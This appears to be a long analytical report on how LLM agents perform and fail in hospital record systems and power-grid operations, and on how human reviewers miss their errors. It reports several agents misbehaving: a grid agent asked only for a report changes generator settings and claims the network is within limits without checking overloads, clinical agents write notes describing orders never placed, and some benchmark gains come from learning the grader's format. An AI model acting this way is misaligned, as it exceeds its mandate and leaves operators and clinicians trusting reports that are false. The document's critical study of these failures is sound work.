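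The agent then has to turn its decision into a FHIR request. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that their base model often chose the right clinical action but sent an entry that the server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. Rejecting a faulty entry is safer than accepting it, provided that the agent notices the error message and tries again or tells someone.

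MedAgentBench does not require a clinical note, but a hospital would. If the agent writes the note from its plan without checking the server, it may report an order for 30 milliequivalents of potassium that the server never accepted. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) lists unexecuted orders and unverified writes among the faults that a plausible final answer can hide. The agent can avoid this error by reading the order back from the server before it writes the note.

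### High scores on short tasks, low scores on long ones

When MedAgentBench appeared, the best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues later reached 91.0% with GPT-4.1. They gave the agent a calculator, tools that build FHIR requests so that the model no longer had to write them itself, and a prompt that required a plan before any action. They also used a different model, so the tools and prompt may not explain the whole gain.

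Adding a memory of corrections raised the score to 98.0%. After a failed task, a model compared the agent's answer with the expected one and wrote a short correction, which went into the prompt for all later tasks. In one task, the agent had to order a new HbA1c test, a measure of long-term blood sugar, if the last result was over a year old, but the instructions didn't cover patients who had never had the test. The memory added the rule used in grading, which was to order one. The corrections came from the same ten task types as the test, so the 98.0% partly reflects what the agent had been shown about how those tasks were graded. On 300 new tasks selected by a physician, the success rate was 88.67%.

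General-purpose models now do about as well. *Cura 1T* reports 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Actava AI, which developed Cura 1T, reports 94.0% for its released model and 97.3% for a version tuned to this one benchmark. Even at 98%, an agent would fail one task in fifty, although some failures are only formatting errors, such as returning one number where the grader expected two.

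MedAgentBench consists mostly of single-step tasks. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 longer tasks based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice and the specialist answered from the chart. The tasks cover 21 specialties and need 27 tool calls on average. The agent has to find the relevant data, interpret it, create the orders and write up the plan. A panel of 11 clinicians reviewed the tasks. The benchmark divides them into 670 checkpoints, which it grades partly by checking the server for the orders the agent should have created and partly by using another model as judge.

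GPT-5.5 fully completed 46.3% of tasks, the highest rate of any model but about half its own rate on MedAgentBench. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. Newer models have come out since and may do better.

Task length alone could account for much of the drop. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, and an agent that passed each one independently 89% of the time would pass all of them in about 46% of tasks. Real checkpoints are not independent, since one early mistake can spoil several later ones, but the calculation shows that a model can handle most steps well and still fail most tasks.

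GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent. Given three attempts at each task, it completed 57.4% of the tasks at least once but only 28.0% all three times. If a hospital tested an agent once on each kind of case and approved it for the kinds it passed, the agent would fail some of those on the next attempt.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints into four categories. The causes below come from their closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

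| Category | What the checkpoint tests | Commonest cause of failure | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Finding the necessary facts | The agent never requested them | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | Interpreting the facts | The agent left out an element, such as a dose or monitoring plan | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Action execution | Creating the right orders | The agent named the action in its note but created no order | 18.8% | 19.4% |
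| Documentation | Writing a complete and sound plan | The note repeated an earlier error | 18.4% | 28.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. The percentages support this only loosely, because a category with more checkpoints will produce more failures even if it is no harder. The most common cause of action failures matters more for a hospital that plans to connect an agent to its ordering system. The agent's note contains the correct action but the order does not exist, and a doctor who reads the note has little reason to suspect this.

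Adding software around the model can prevent some of these failures. Tang and Wang ran eight agents on PhysicianBench and two other sets of healthcare tasks, with and without software that tracks the workflow, verifies actions and helps the agent recover from errors. With the software, the share of tasks solved within three attempts rose in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and task set. Allowing three attempts makes sense on a test server that resets each time, but in a hospital the first attempt may already have placed an order.

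### A wrong diagnosis and a missing referral

Claude Opus 4.6 made errors in all four categories in one PhysicianBench run. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency. Her adrenal glands made too little cortisol because long-term use of steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed the signal from her pituitary gland. They still made aldosterone, the hormone that helps the body retain salt. She had written to her endocrinologist about fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat, and the agent had to review her treatment and write a plan.

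The patient's coded diagnosis was only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified". The agent retrieved a telephone note that gave the cause in free text, and described the note as "very informative". It then wrote a plan for primary adrenal insufficiency, or Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. Its main evidence was a high level of renin, a hormone that rises when the body is short of salt. But the patient was taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can also raise renin, and her aldosterone was not low, although it usually is in Addison's disease.

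The plan recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone. The patient did not need it, and it can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload. She already had high blood pressure. Such outright wrong conclusions were rare in both models that Liu and colleagues compared closely, so this run shows an unusually severe reasoning failure.

The action failure in this run, according to Liu and colleagues, was that the agent included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never created the order. However, the extract of the plan they print advises a referral if the patient's blood pressure remains poorly controlled after four to six weeks. By that wording, an immediate order would have been premature, so the case is a weaker example than their description suggests. The general finding does not depend on this case, since orders that existed only in the note were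 the most common action failure for both models.

Fixing that fault alone would not have protected this patient, because an agent that reliably turned every recommendation into an order would also have prescribed the fludrocortisone.

### How a false diagnosis spreads through a chart

The agent saved its plan as a file on a test server, where it could not harm anyone. The same mistake could harm a patient if a hospital's agent made it in a live record and a hurried endocrinologist approved the entries. Each step in the hypothetical sequence that follows is an ordinary use of a medical record.

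The problem list changes from "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified" to "primary adrenal insufficiency". The new entry is more precise, so the next reader has a reason to trust it more. Fludrocortisone, the standard drug for this condition, now appears on the medication list, so a doctor who wonders about the diagnosis will see what looks like confirmation. Billing staff derive a code from the signed note and send it to the insurer.

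Some weeks later her potassium falls, a known effect of the drug. The low result triggers an alert, or an agent doing the potassium task described above orders replacement potassium. The order follows the dosing rule exactly, but it treats a side effect of a drug she should not be taking.

Then she arrives in an emergency department, where a language model summarises her chart. Newer documents have pushed the telephone note down the list. A system like Saint-Luc's, which always includes chronic conditions but only a limited number of documents, would show Addison's disease and might leave out the only note that contradicts it. The emergency physician copies the diagnosis into her own note. Two departments now appear to agree, although both entries come from the same error.

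Software that checks the summary only against the chart will pass the diagnosis. A later model might detect the contradiction if asked to audit the whole record, but current agents do not do this reliably. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in hospital data, such as impossible measurements and conflicting demographic details, and asked agents to find them. Exhaustive auditing remained difficult even for the newest models. The test is strict, since an agent that misses one required group of errors fails the whole task, but a plausible wrong diagnosis is probably harder to spot than an impossible measurement.

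PhysicianBench measures the beginning of this chain. Within a single task, errors from earlier steps were the main cause of documentation failures in the two models the team compared. It cannot measure the rest because each task starts with a fresh copy of the record, which the software deletes afterwards, so no later doctor or model reads what the agent wrote. MedAgentBench and FHIR-AgentBench don't follow errors into later notes either. To estimate how far a false diagnosis spreads, researchers would have to follow entries through live records for months and count the notes, codes and orders that depend on them.

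An agent's memory can also carry an error from one patient to many. In Chen and colleagues' work, the correction about missing HbA1c results also changed how the agent handled the potassium task, which had no correction of its own. That change happened to be an improvement, but a mistaken correction could spread in the same way. Chen and colleagues therefore want physicians to oversee what the agent learns and hospitals to record where each correction came from.

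### What hospitals allow, and what they can undo

Most write actions now in use in hospitals, such as scribe notes and the orders that Epic's and Oracle's software prepares, need a clinician's approval. The clearest exception is Epic's chest X-ray tool, which enters incidental findings in the record.

None of these vendors describes a live agent that prescribes or cancels a drug, or refers a patient, entirely by itself, though agents have done all three on the benchmarks' test servers. Chen and colleagues recommend that in real use agents only propose starting or stopping a medicine, and that physicians decide. FHIR can represent this distinction because a prescription entry has an intent, such as "proposal" or "order", and a status, such as "draft" or "active". A hospital can set an agent's permissions so that it creates only drafts.

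Cancelling an order needs as much care as placing one. In one of the new tasks, the agent had to find duplicate orders for heparin, which prevents blood clots, and stop the older one, but it was unable to record the cancellation. In another, it had to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It cancelled one order for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron but missed a second, which named the drug only in free text. The doctor would then believe the patient was off the drug while the second order was still active. The opposite error is also dangerous, because cancelling a patient's only heparin order could leave them unprotected against clots until someone noticed.

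Whether staff can reverse a write depends mostly on what has happened outside the record since. They can cancel the fludrocortisone without harm until the patient takes the first tablet. After a month of tablets, cancelling the order stops the drug but does not by itself remove the excess fluid. Staff can easily cancel an appointment, but it is harder to undo a message telling a patient that she has Addison's disease, because she may already have changed how she takes her medicines.

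The agent may be unable to correct its own mistake. In PhysicianBench it had tools to search the record and create entries, but none to amend or withdraw an order, so an agent that noticed a mistake could only have added another entry. Staff in a real hospital can mark a false diagnosis as entered in error, and FHIR has a status for this, but that corrects only the one entry. It does not change the sentence the emergency physician copied into her note, the code the insurer received or a letter already sent to another hospital. Someone has to find each of those separately, which is much easier if the record shows that an agent wrote the original entry and when.

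## Wrong calculations and advice in grid operations

A reader can check a summary of a patient's chart against the chart, but checking a statement about power flows requires solving equations, and an LLM writes a wrong flow as fluently as a right one. Most LLM systems for the grid therefore leave the arithmetic to a solver. This removes the crudest errors, but the LLM still selects which grid the solver works on and what it calculates, and writes the answer that the operator reads.

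### Why text prediction fails at power flow

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The power entering the network at bus i depends on the voltage there and at every neighbouring bus:

P_i = V_i × Σ_j V_j (G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j))

V is the size of the voltage, θ is its angle (its timing relative to a reference bus), and G and B describe the lines. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which does no useful work but helps keep voltages up. The equations for all the buses have to be solved together, because each bus's voltage also appears in its neighbours' equations. A solver starts from a guess, measures how far the equations are from balancing, corrects all the voltages and repeats until the mismatch is negligible. On a 14-bus test network, this takes about four rounds.

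The way an LLM generates text does not ensure that the power flowing into a bus equals the power flowing out. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial by Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (July 2026), shows the problem on a textbook exercise with three loads. GPT-4o gave the correct active power (900 W) and apparent power (913.2 VA), but gave the reactive power as 100 var. The correct value follows from the other two and is √(913.2² − 900²) = 154.7 var. A reader would have had to redo the calculation to notice the error. The model got it right when the prompt included two worked examples.

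The remedy is to embed power-system tools in language models, which Xie (2024) named as a research direction before most of the systems that use it appeared. Rojas and colleagues turn the idea into a rule they call solver-grounded design, under which a system may report a number only if a trusted tool computed it and the result passed an explicit check. The check tests physical limits, such as those on voltages and line flows, and compares each number in the written answer with the solver's output, to within a tolerance such as 0.001 of nominal voltage or 1% of a line's flow. If any test fails, the system should report the failure and give no number.

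### One question, from the operator to the answer

The tutorial includes a trace of GridDebugAgent, an agent built on GPT-4o, working on the 14-bus network. The user asks it to disconnect line 2-3 and report any voltage violations or overloads.

The agent first chooses its tools. It saves a copy of the network, calls a function that opens the line, runs a power flow and calls a function that checks voltages. It also has to translate "line 2-3", the line between buses 2 and 3, into the software's own number for that line.

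The solver then needs a network model and operating data. A test network comes with fixed loads and generator settings, but in a control room the EMS would have to supply the current breaker positions, loads and generation from its latest state estimate.

The power flow converges, and the voltage check shows two buses at 1.070 and 1.090 per unit (7% and 9% above nominal), over this run's limit of 1.05. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05, runs the power flow again and finds no voltage violations. It then writes in its explanation that the outage caused the high voltages, the new settings removed all violations, and the network is within limits.

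Rojas and colleagues present this as a successful repair, and the voltages in the answer do match the solver's. But the user had asked for a report, and the agent went on to change generator settings. The user had also asked about overloads, but the trace shows only voltage checks, which are not enough to support the agent's statement that the network is within limits. This does no harm in a simulation, but an operator who read the same statement during a real outage might assume that somebody had checked the lines.

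### Errors that a correct solver leaves in place

A solver can return an exact answer for the wrong grid. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes and runs Python code for ANDES, a power-flow simulator. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. The paper reports that one of the most common faults in LLM-written code for power systems is confusing a built-in test case with a file the user has uploaded.

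The paper's screenshots show how a repair could introduce this fault. A script failed because it tried to load a local file that did not exist. A second model fixed the code by switching to the simulator's built-in 39-bus case, and the fix passed validation because the new script ran without errors. The user in the demonstration probably wanted the built-in case. But if an engineer had mistyped the name of her own network file, the same repair would have given her results for the built-in case instead of her network.

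An LLM agent may also invent a name, such as a class of data that the software doesn't have or an identifier for a device. If nothing has that name, the program stops and the error is obvious. If the name happens to match another device, the program changes the wrong device and continues. To reduce this risk, She and colleagues put the real identifiers from the loaded case into the prompt.

Small words and units can also change the problem. In a sample dialogue with GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory, the user asks to increase the load at a bus "to 50MW" (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025). An agent that read this as "by 50 MW" would calculate correctly but for the wrong load. GridMind's results also include a line numbered 0, because its software numbers lines from zero. If the control room's diagram numbers them from one, an answer that gives only the number points to the wrong line.

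Stale data is harder to spot, because every number was once correct. GridMind stores its latest solution and a log of changes made in the conversation, such as a load the user has raised. If the log has no new entries, it reuses the solution. This is enough for a test case, which changes only when the user changes it. On a live grid, a breaker can open between two questions, and the agent would need a fresh estimate from the EMS to detect this. Long conversations add another risk. Rojas and colleagues warn that an agent may drop or paraphrase details, including which network is active, when its working memory fills up.

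When a solver fails to converge on a solution, the last numbers it tried may still be in memory, even though they describe no possible state of the grid. The failure can mean that the input data is bad, or that the grid could not operate under those conditions, which is when the operator most needs to know. Rojas and colleagues consider reporting a non-converged case as optimal the most damaging status error, and they want developers to count it separately. A program can finish without an error message even though its power flow calculation failed, so finishing without an error is not evidence of convergence.

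Voltage limits are easily misread because they differ between studies. GridMind reported no voltage violations on a 118-bus network, although several buses were at 1.06 per unit. GridDebugAgent, which uses a limit of 1.05, would have flagged each of them. Either limit can be correct, but an operator needs the one that applies to her equipment, which a solver cannot determine.

In a subtler case from GridMind's demonstration log, the agent reported that its calculation had converged and rated the convergence as good, but it also reported a load of 4,242 MW against generation of 3,868.4 MW. A grid cannot run with generation 373.6 MW below load. The agent pointed out the discrepancy, suggested a mismatch in load scaling or reporting, and advised the user to check. But GridMind's design calls for automatic recovery when the power balance is off by more than a very small tolerance, and the log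 shows that the user received the result with a quality score of 7.2 out of 10. The tolerance may apply to the solver's internal balance and not to the totals in the summary.

In the same log, the most heavily loaded line is at 3.97% of its limit. In the paper's outage test on the 118-bus network, most models reported a worst overload of 137%. Losing one line would rarely raise the loading on another more than thirtyfold, so the two runs probably used different ratings, units or operating points. Jin and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

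The check that Rojas and colleagues propose would catch a misquoted voltage or a broken limit, but by itself it would miss most of the errors above. If the agent loads yesterday's network, the solver can still return a feasible result and the answer can quote it accurately. A person or another program has to confirm that the inputs match the question. Checking proposed actions, rather than reported numbers, is a separate safeguard.

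### With and without a solver

Rojas and colleagues ran four comparisons to measure how much the tools help. Three of them involve a solver. The fourth doesn't, because it involves forecasting the next day's wind, which can't be found by solving an equation.

| Task | Measure | LLM alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging electric vehicles at a site with a 50 kW cap, 20 days | Energy not delivered per day | 209 kWh (GPT-4o), 265 kWh (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 28 kWh with either model |
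| Power flow on the 118-bus network, 40 variants | Average error in a line's flow | 54 to 99 MW, depending on the model | Below 0.003 MW |
| Repairing faulty network states, 39 scenarios | Scenarios fully repaired | 3 | 17 |
| Wind power over 48 hours | Average of two error measures | 241 kW (best combination of model and prompt) | No solver; 316 kW for a small trained neural network |

In the charging task, the agent matched the solver on every measure with both models. Rojas and colleagues rightly say that this was expected, because the agent called the same solver. The comparison tested whether the LLM would introduce errors by misreading the request or misreporting the answer, and over 20 days it did not. The site's cap made it impossible to deliver the remaining 28 kWh.

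When the models worked alone, GPT-4o's schedules peaked at 77 kW on average, well over the cap. Sonnet's peaked at 28 kW on average, leaving capacity unused while cars went without charge. According to the tutorial, both models exceeded the cap, but at that average Sonnet can have done so only on some days. Both schedules cost less than the best possible one, at $95 and $63 a day against $101, because they delivered less electricity, so an operator who compared only costs would have picked the worst schedule.

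The power-flow test is the clearest evidence against letting a model do the arithmetic. Rojas and colleagues changed the loads and generator settings at random so that the models couldn't recall published solutions. GPT-5.5's average error per line was 3 MW on the 14-bus network and 99 MW on the 118-bus network, where its predecessor GPT-5.4 averaged 54 MW. On the larger network, GPT-5.5's reported flows left an average imbalance of 83 MW at each bus. The average bus in the standard version of that network draws only about 36 MW, based on GridMind's figure for the total load.

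The voltages looked much better, with an average error of 0.007 per unit on the same network. Voltages on a working grid are nearly always close to 1 per unit, so a plausible guess will be close to the true value. An engineer who spot-checked the voltages might have trusted the flows as well.

The repair test was a less even comparison because GridDebugAgent could simulate, look at the result and try again up to 50 times, while the model alone proposed one action without a simulator. The gap between 17 and 3 therefore reflects both repeated attempts and access to a solver. The agent cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237, and the model alone cut it to 475.

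GridDebugAgent's success also fell as the networks grew. Out of 13 scenarios on each network, it repaired 8 with 14 buses, 6 with 30 and 3 with 57, where it often ran out of attempts. Planning models of real grids can have 150,000 buses. The test used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one might need fewer attempts. But even with a perfect solver, the agent had to work out which generator to adjust. The team counted violations by running the solver again, so the agent could not score by declaring a broken network fixed.

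For wind power, the LLM made the forecasts itself. No combination of model and prompt was the most accurate at every time horizon, and adding to the prompt sometimes increased the error. With the simplest prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's 48-hour error was 1,072 kW. A second prompt, which stated some turbine physics and fixed the output format, cut the error to 403 kW, and adding weather data and grouping the readings into 16 levels cut it further, to 241 kW. The same additions to that second prompt raised Claude Sonnet's 3-hour error from 167 to 1,105 kW, on turbines that produce at most about 1,500 kW.

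The LLM's advantage over the neural network at 48 hours is doubtful. The weather input came from ERA5, which reconstructs past weather from observations, so the LLM may have had information that no forecaster would have in advance. The neural network's two error figures at 48 hours are also impossible as printed, because the root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error. If the table swaps them, the average is unaffected. A program can check that a forecast has 288 values within the turbine's range, but nobody can check its accuracy until the forecast period has passed.

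### Perfect scores and what produced them

GridMind and PFAgent both report success rates of 100%. In GridMind, six models each solved the 118-bus dispatch problem using a solver, which suggests a small model can handle a clear request with a few well-defined tools.

The outage test was harder to grade because Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for it. They asked each model for the five most critical lines and the worst overload that would follow from losing one. Five models named the same lines and reported 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced line 6 with line 9 and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found stress the others missed. Either the other five models overlooked the worst outage on the network, or GPT-5 Mini gave a wrong overload despite having the same solver. Four of its five lines matched the other models' lists, so an operator would have had little reason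 to doubt its answer. An ordinary program that sorted all the outages by overload would have shown which answer was right.

Speed also limits the use of such agents in a control room. The outage ranking took between 25 and 93 seconds, depending on the model. At the rate Kroposki describes, 1,000 alarms an hour, about 25 alarms could arrive during the slowest run.

PFAgent's test had 100 conversations of three requests each, with later requests building on earlier changes. (Rojas and colleagues use the same name for a different system.) A general-purpose model without help passed none. Its code looked reasonable and earned 84% of the marks for using the simulator's functions correctly, but none of it ran. A version trained on examples passed 58%. When She and colleagues gave the model passages from the simulator's manual, sample code and the list of real device names, it passed all 100.

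Part of that success comes from ordinary software. When PFAgent recognises a standard type of request, it bypasses the LLM and fills in a prepared script. This is a sensible way to build a reliable tool, but it means the perfect score doesn't measure how well the LLM writes code for an unfamiliar request.

She and colleagues then enlarged the test to 164 conversations with harder tasks, and the pass rate fell to 61% (100 conversations). They traced nearly all the failures to the way the agent coded line outages. After they added rules to its prompt, it passed all 164 of the same conversations. They report that the failing code was semantically correct but not in the form required for grading. The new rules therefore taught the agent the grader's required format as well as the simulator's. Testing the agent on new conversations would show how much of the improvement carries over.

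The results support PNNL's general approach of combining language models with physical simulation more strongly than they support any particular success rate. All these tests used small published networks with clean data. A utility's own model has missing meters, outdated ratings and equipment listed under several names, and none of the experiments measured how an agent performs under those conditions.

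### What models know about the grid

A solver cannot determine which procedure applies, what an alarm usually means or whether a protection setting is sensible. A language model's answers to such questions depend on the knowledge it has learned and the documents it receives. In December 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit body that works for utilities, published the first large test of this knowledge (EPRI, 2025). Ninety-four specialists wrote more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics, and EPRI ran each model three times.

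In EPRI's tests, the leading models scored 83–86% on multiple-choice questions. When EPRI asked for open-ended answers instead, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on average, and the top models got 46–71% of the expert-level questions right. The lower scores are more relevant to grid operations because operators don't have a list of options to choose from.

EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives results for individual models, weighted so that harder questions count more. With web search available in both formats, four models each scored 88% on multiple choice, but with free answers GPT-5 scored 67%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63% and Grok 4 52%. A utility using the multiple-choice scores would have had little basis for choosing among the four, even though their free-answer scores differed by up to 15 points.

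The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. EPRI made only a subset of the questions open-ended, according to its interactive summary (EPRI, 2026), so the average may depend on which ones it chose. Published figures for the hardest questions also differ. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reported 63% for GPT-5 and 46–59% for the other four models. These figures don't account for the 71% at the top of EPRI's range.

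Letting the models search the web added only 2–4 points and sometimes brought in misleading material. In EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), models that a utility can run on its own machines scored about 81% on multiple-choice questions, close behind the commercial models. This matters to grid operators who cannot send operational data to a supplier's cloud.

These scores are all for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. EPRI has since turned the test into a live benchmark that adds new models as they appear. EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* still reports the same pattern, with lower accuracy on expert-level tasks and free-response questions and only a small benefit from web search. EPRI expects the largest gains to come from combining models with a utility's own data and tools, but has not yet tested this.

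Based on the results, EPRI Journal recommends starting with work in which errors are easy to detect and have limited effects, and continuing to have engineers review anything that affects safety or reliability. EPRI's own aLLarMa application answers plain-language questions about alarms and grid data, and its 2026 version also suggests basic actions. EPRI (2026) claims that the application keeps operational data separate from the LLM and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but offers no test results for this. Separating the data may well stop the model from inventing a voltage reading, but it would not stop the model from misinterpreting a real one or suggesting the wrong response to it.

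In another EPRI prototype, ChatGPT diagnoses a fault from a screenshot of a waveform. The LLM makes the technical judgment itself, without a solver.

### Outage review at the California ISO

The best-known production system is used for maintenance outages. The California Independent System Operator (ISO), which runs the grid for most of the state, decides which equipment its owners may take out of service the next day. Each approved outage removes a line, transformer or generator that the grid might need if something else fails.

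According to the vendor, the system analyses more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes. Separate agents manage the workflow, advise the reviewers and monitor the process. The ISO's reviewers keep final authority over every request, so under the levels of authority described earlier, the system only recommends.

Reviewing outage requests suits an LLM better than handling a live emergency does. The requests arrive partly as text, reviewers have hours rather than seconds, and they can refuse or reschedule an outage before anyone opens a breaker. But an agent that misread the dates on one request could miss a conflict with another. Two lines may each be safe to remove alone but leave the grid without N-1 security if both are out at once.

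The vendor's figures measure speed, and no independent error rate for the system is public. The most useful error rate would be the share of requests passed by the system that the ISO's engineers would have refused without its help. An unnecessary warning takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a missed conflict looks the same as a request with no problem.

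## What human reviewers catch and miss

California's outage reviewers, clinicians who sign scribe notes and doctors who approve an agent's orders all read what a model has produced and are supposed to stop its mistakes. This review is the main safeguard in most of the systems described so far, and its value depends on how many errors the reviewers find.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, affects even careful people. A doctor can read every line of a draft, improve the wording and still approve a wrong dose, because the dose looks plausible and checking it means opening another screen.

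### What makes checking harder

A reviewer who notices an error may still fail to correct it because of time pressure or interruptions. In the summer of 2025, a healthy man in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening. The newsletter writer rationals, in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, traces the letter to a summary from Anima Health's tool Annie. The man had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes. According to the NHS, a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original version. A nurse questioned the entry the day after the letter arrived, when the man came in for a blood test and could tell her it was wrong.

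Fluent text removes a useful warning sign, because a hurried colleague's note often looks hurried and a model's draft never does.

Reviewers also become less attentive when errors are rare. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot of an AI scribe at University of California, Davis Health, in which 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors. One of the other notes included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin, which nobody had prescribed. Clinicians signed nearly 15% of the notes without any edits. Most of those notes may have needed none, but a clinician who keeps finding nothing wrong has less and less reason to check the next note closely.

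Checking is hardest when the reviewer can't easily see the source. A doctor can check a scribe's note against her memory of the visit. To check a summary of a ten-year chart for a patient she has never met, she has to open the old notes.

### Discharge summaries in a children's emergency department

A trial posted on medRxiv in October 2026 counted specific errors before and after doctors reviewed draft discharge documents. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their documents produced from the usual templates or drafted by an open model running on the hospital's own machines. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had model-written drafts.

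Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). An abbreviation such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and each expansion reads like ordinary medical prose. An invented finding may clash with what the doctor remembers of the child, whereas a wrong expansion corresponds to an abbreviation in the notes.

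The missed errors seem to have done little damage. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final physicians' records as seriously consequential, and families understood both kinds of document equally well. But the trial included only 58 model-drafted records, so it could have found no serious errors even if the true rate were as high as about 5%. It also took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

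The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but missed 16 wrong expansions. A hospital that tracked only edits would have concluded that its staff were reviewing carefully.

Editing can also remove useful material. In a South Korean study described by JUCM, six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases. The notes they wrote with a model's help scored higher for completeness than those they wrote manually (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5), but the model's unedited drafts scored highest (4.34). Some of the detail the physicians cut may have been unnecessary.

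### Patient messages with planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro, Ratwani and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages, whereas the discharge trial relied on errors that the model happened to make. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

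Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately correct each error. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so roughly four to eight of them edited each draft without adequately correcting its error. Three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe to use.

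According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts made the physicians less watchful, which they call "vigilance decrement". Their experiment did not vary the error rate, so it cannot confirm this. If they are right, reviewers in clinics may do worse, because real drafts should be faulty less often than the simulated ones, of which more than a fifth were faulty. However, the physicians were answering fictional patients and risked nothing by missing an error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and almost always needed to edit those they used.

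A 2024 study from Mass General Brigham, involving six radiation oncologists, used GPT-4 to draft replies to 100 hypothetical patient queries. Bitterman, one of the researchers, told TechTarget that a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution", because clinicians who rely more on the models could miss harmful errors. The count from the later simulation supported her warning.

Wrong clinical advice can be harder to resist than a wrong sentence in a letter. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes) describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice attached. Physicians made the harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the researchers had steered the advice towards it, against 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Because the researchers designed the advice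 to mislead, the result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary model error.

Doctors may keep trusting an AI's judgment even when they see evidence against it. OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a Spanish study in which over 200 physicians often trusted wrong treatment recommendations that patients' recovery data contradicted. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) appears to cover the same study, and reports that the treatment had no effect in one of the study's two experiments.

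### Why fewer errors may not mean much less harm

If a share *e* of drafts contains a harmful error and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of all drafts that pass review with a harmful error is *e* × (1 − *c*). A better model lowers *e*, but if it also makes reviewers less attentive, *c* falls too and part of the benefit is lost.

The table applies this to 1,000 drafts. The numbers are illustrative, but 5% is close to the rate of serious errors in the UC Davis notes. The two catch rates are close to those in the discharge trial (24 of 44 errors of both kinds, or 55%) and the message simulation (25–35%).

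| | Harmful errors | Caught | Get through | Drafts read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (5% error), reviewers catch 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 33 |
| Better model (2% error), reviewers still catch 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 83 |
| Better model (2% error), reviewers catch 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 167 |

The better model makes 60% fewer errors. If reviewers stay as alert as before, harm also falls by 60%, but if they relax, it falls by only 30%, from 2% of drafts to 1.4%. They might relax because they find errors less often. As the last column shows, a doctor who used to find an error in every 33 drafts now finds one in every 167.

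In this example the better model is never worse than the old one, because even if reviewers caught none of its errors, the same 2% would get through. A smaller improvement could let through more errors than before, for instance if the new model erred in 3% of drafts and reviewers caught less than a third of those errors.

Even when reviewers stay equally alert, harm can fall more slowly than errors if the new model mainly eliminates errors that they already catch. In the discharge trial, doctors missed 4 unsupported additions and 16 wrongly expanded abbreviations. A new model that made no unsupported additions but expanded abbreviations as badly as before would make half as many errors, but the number that doctors missed would fall only from 20 to 16.

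### The model as the reviewer

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a model checks clinicians' decisions rather than the other way around. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and handle the full range of primary care.

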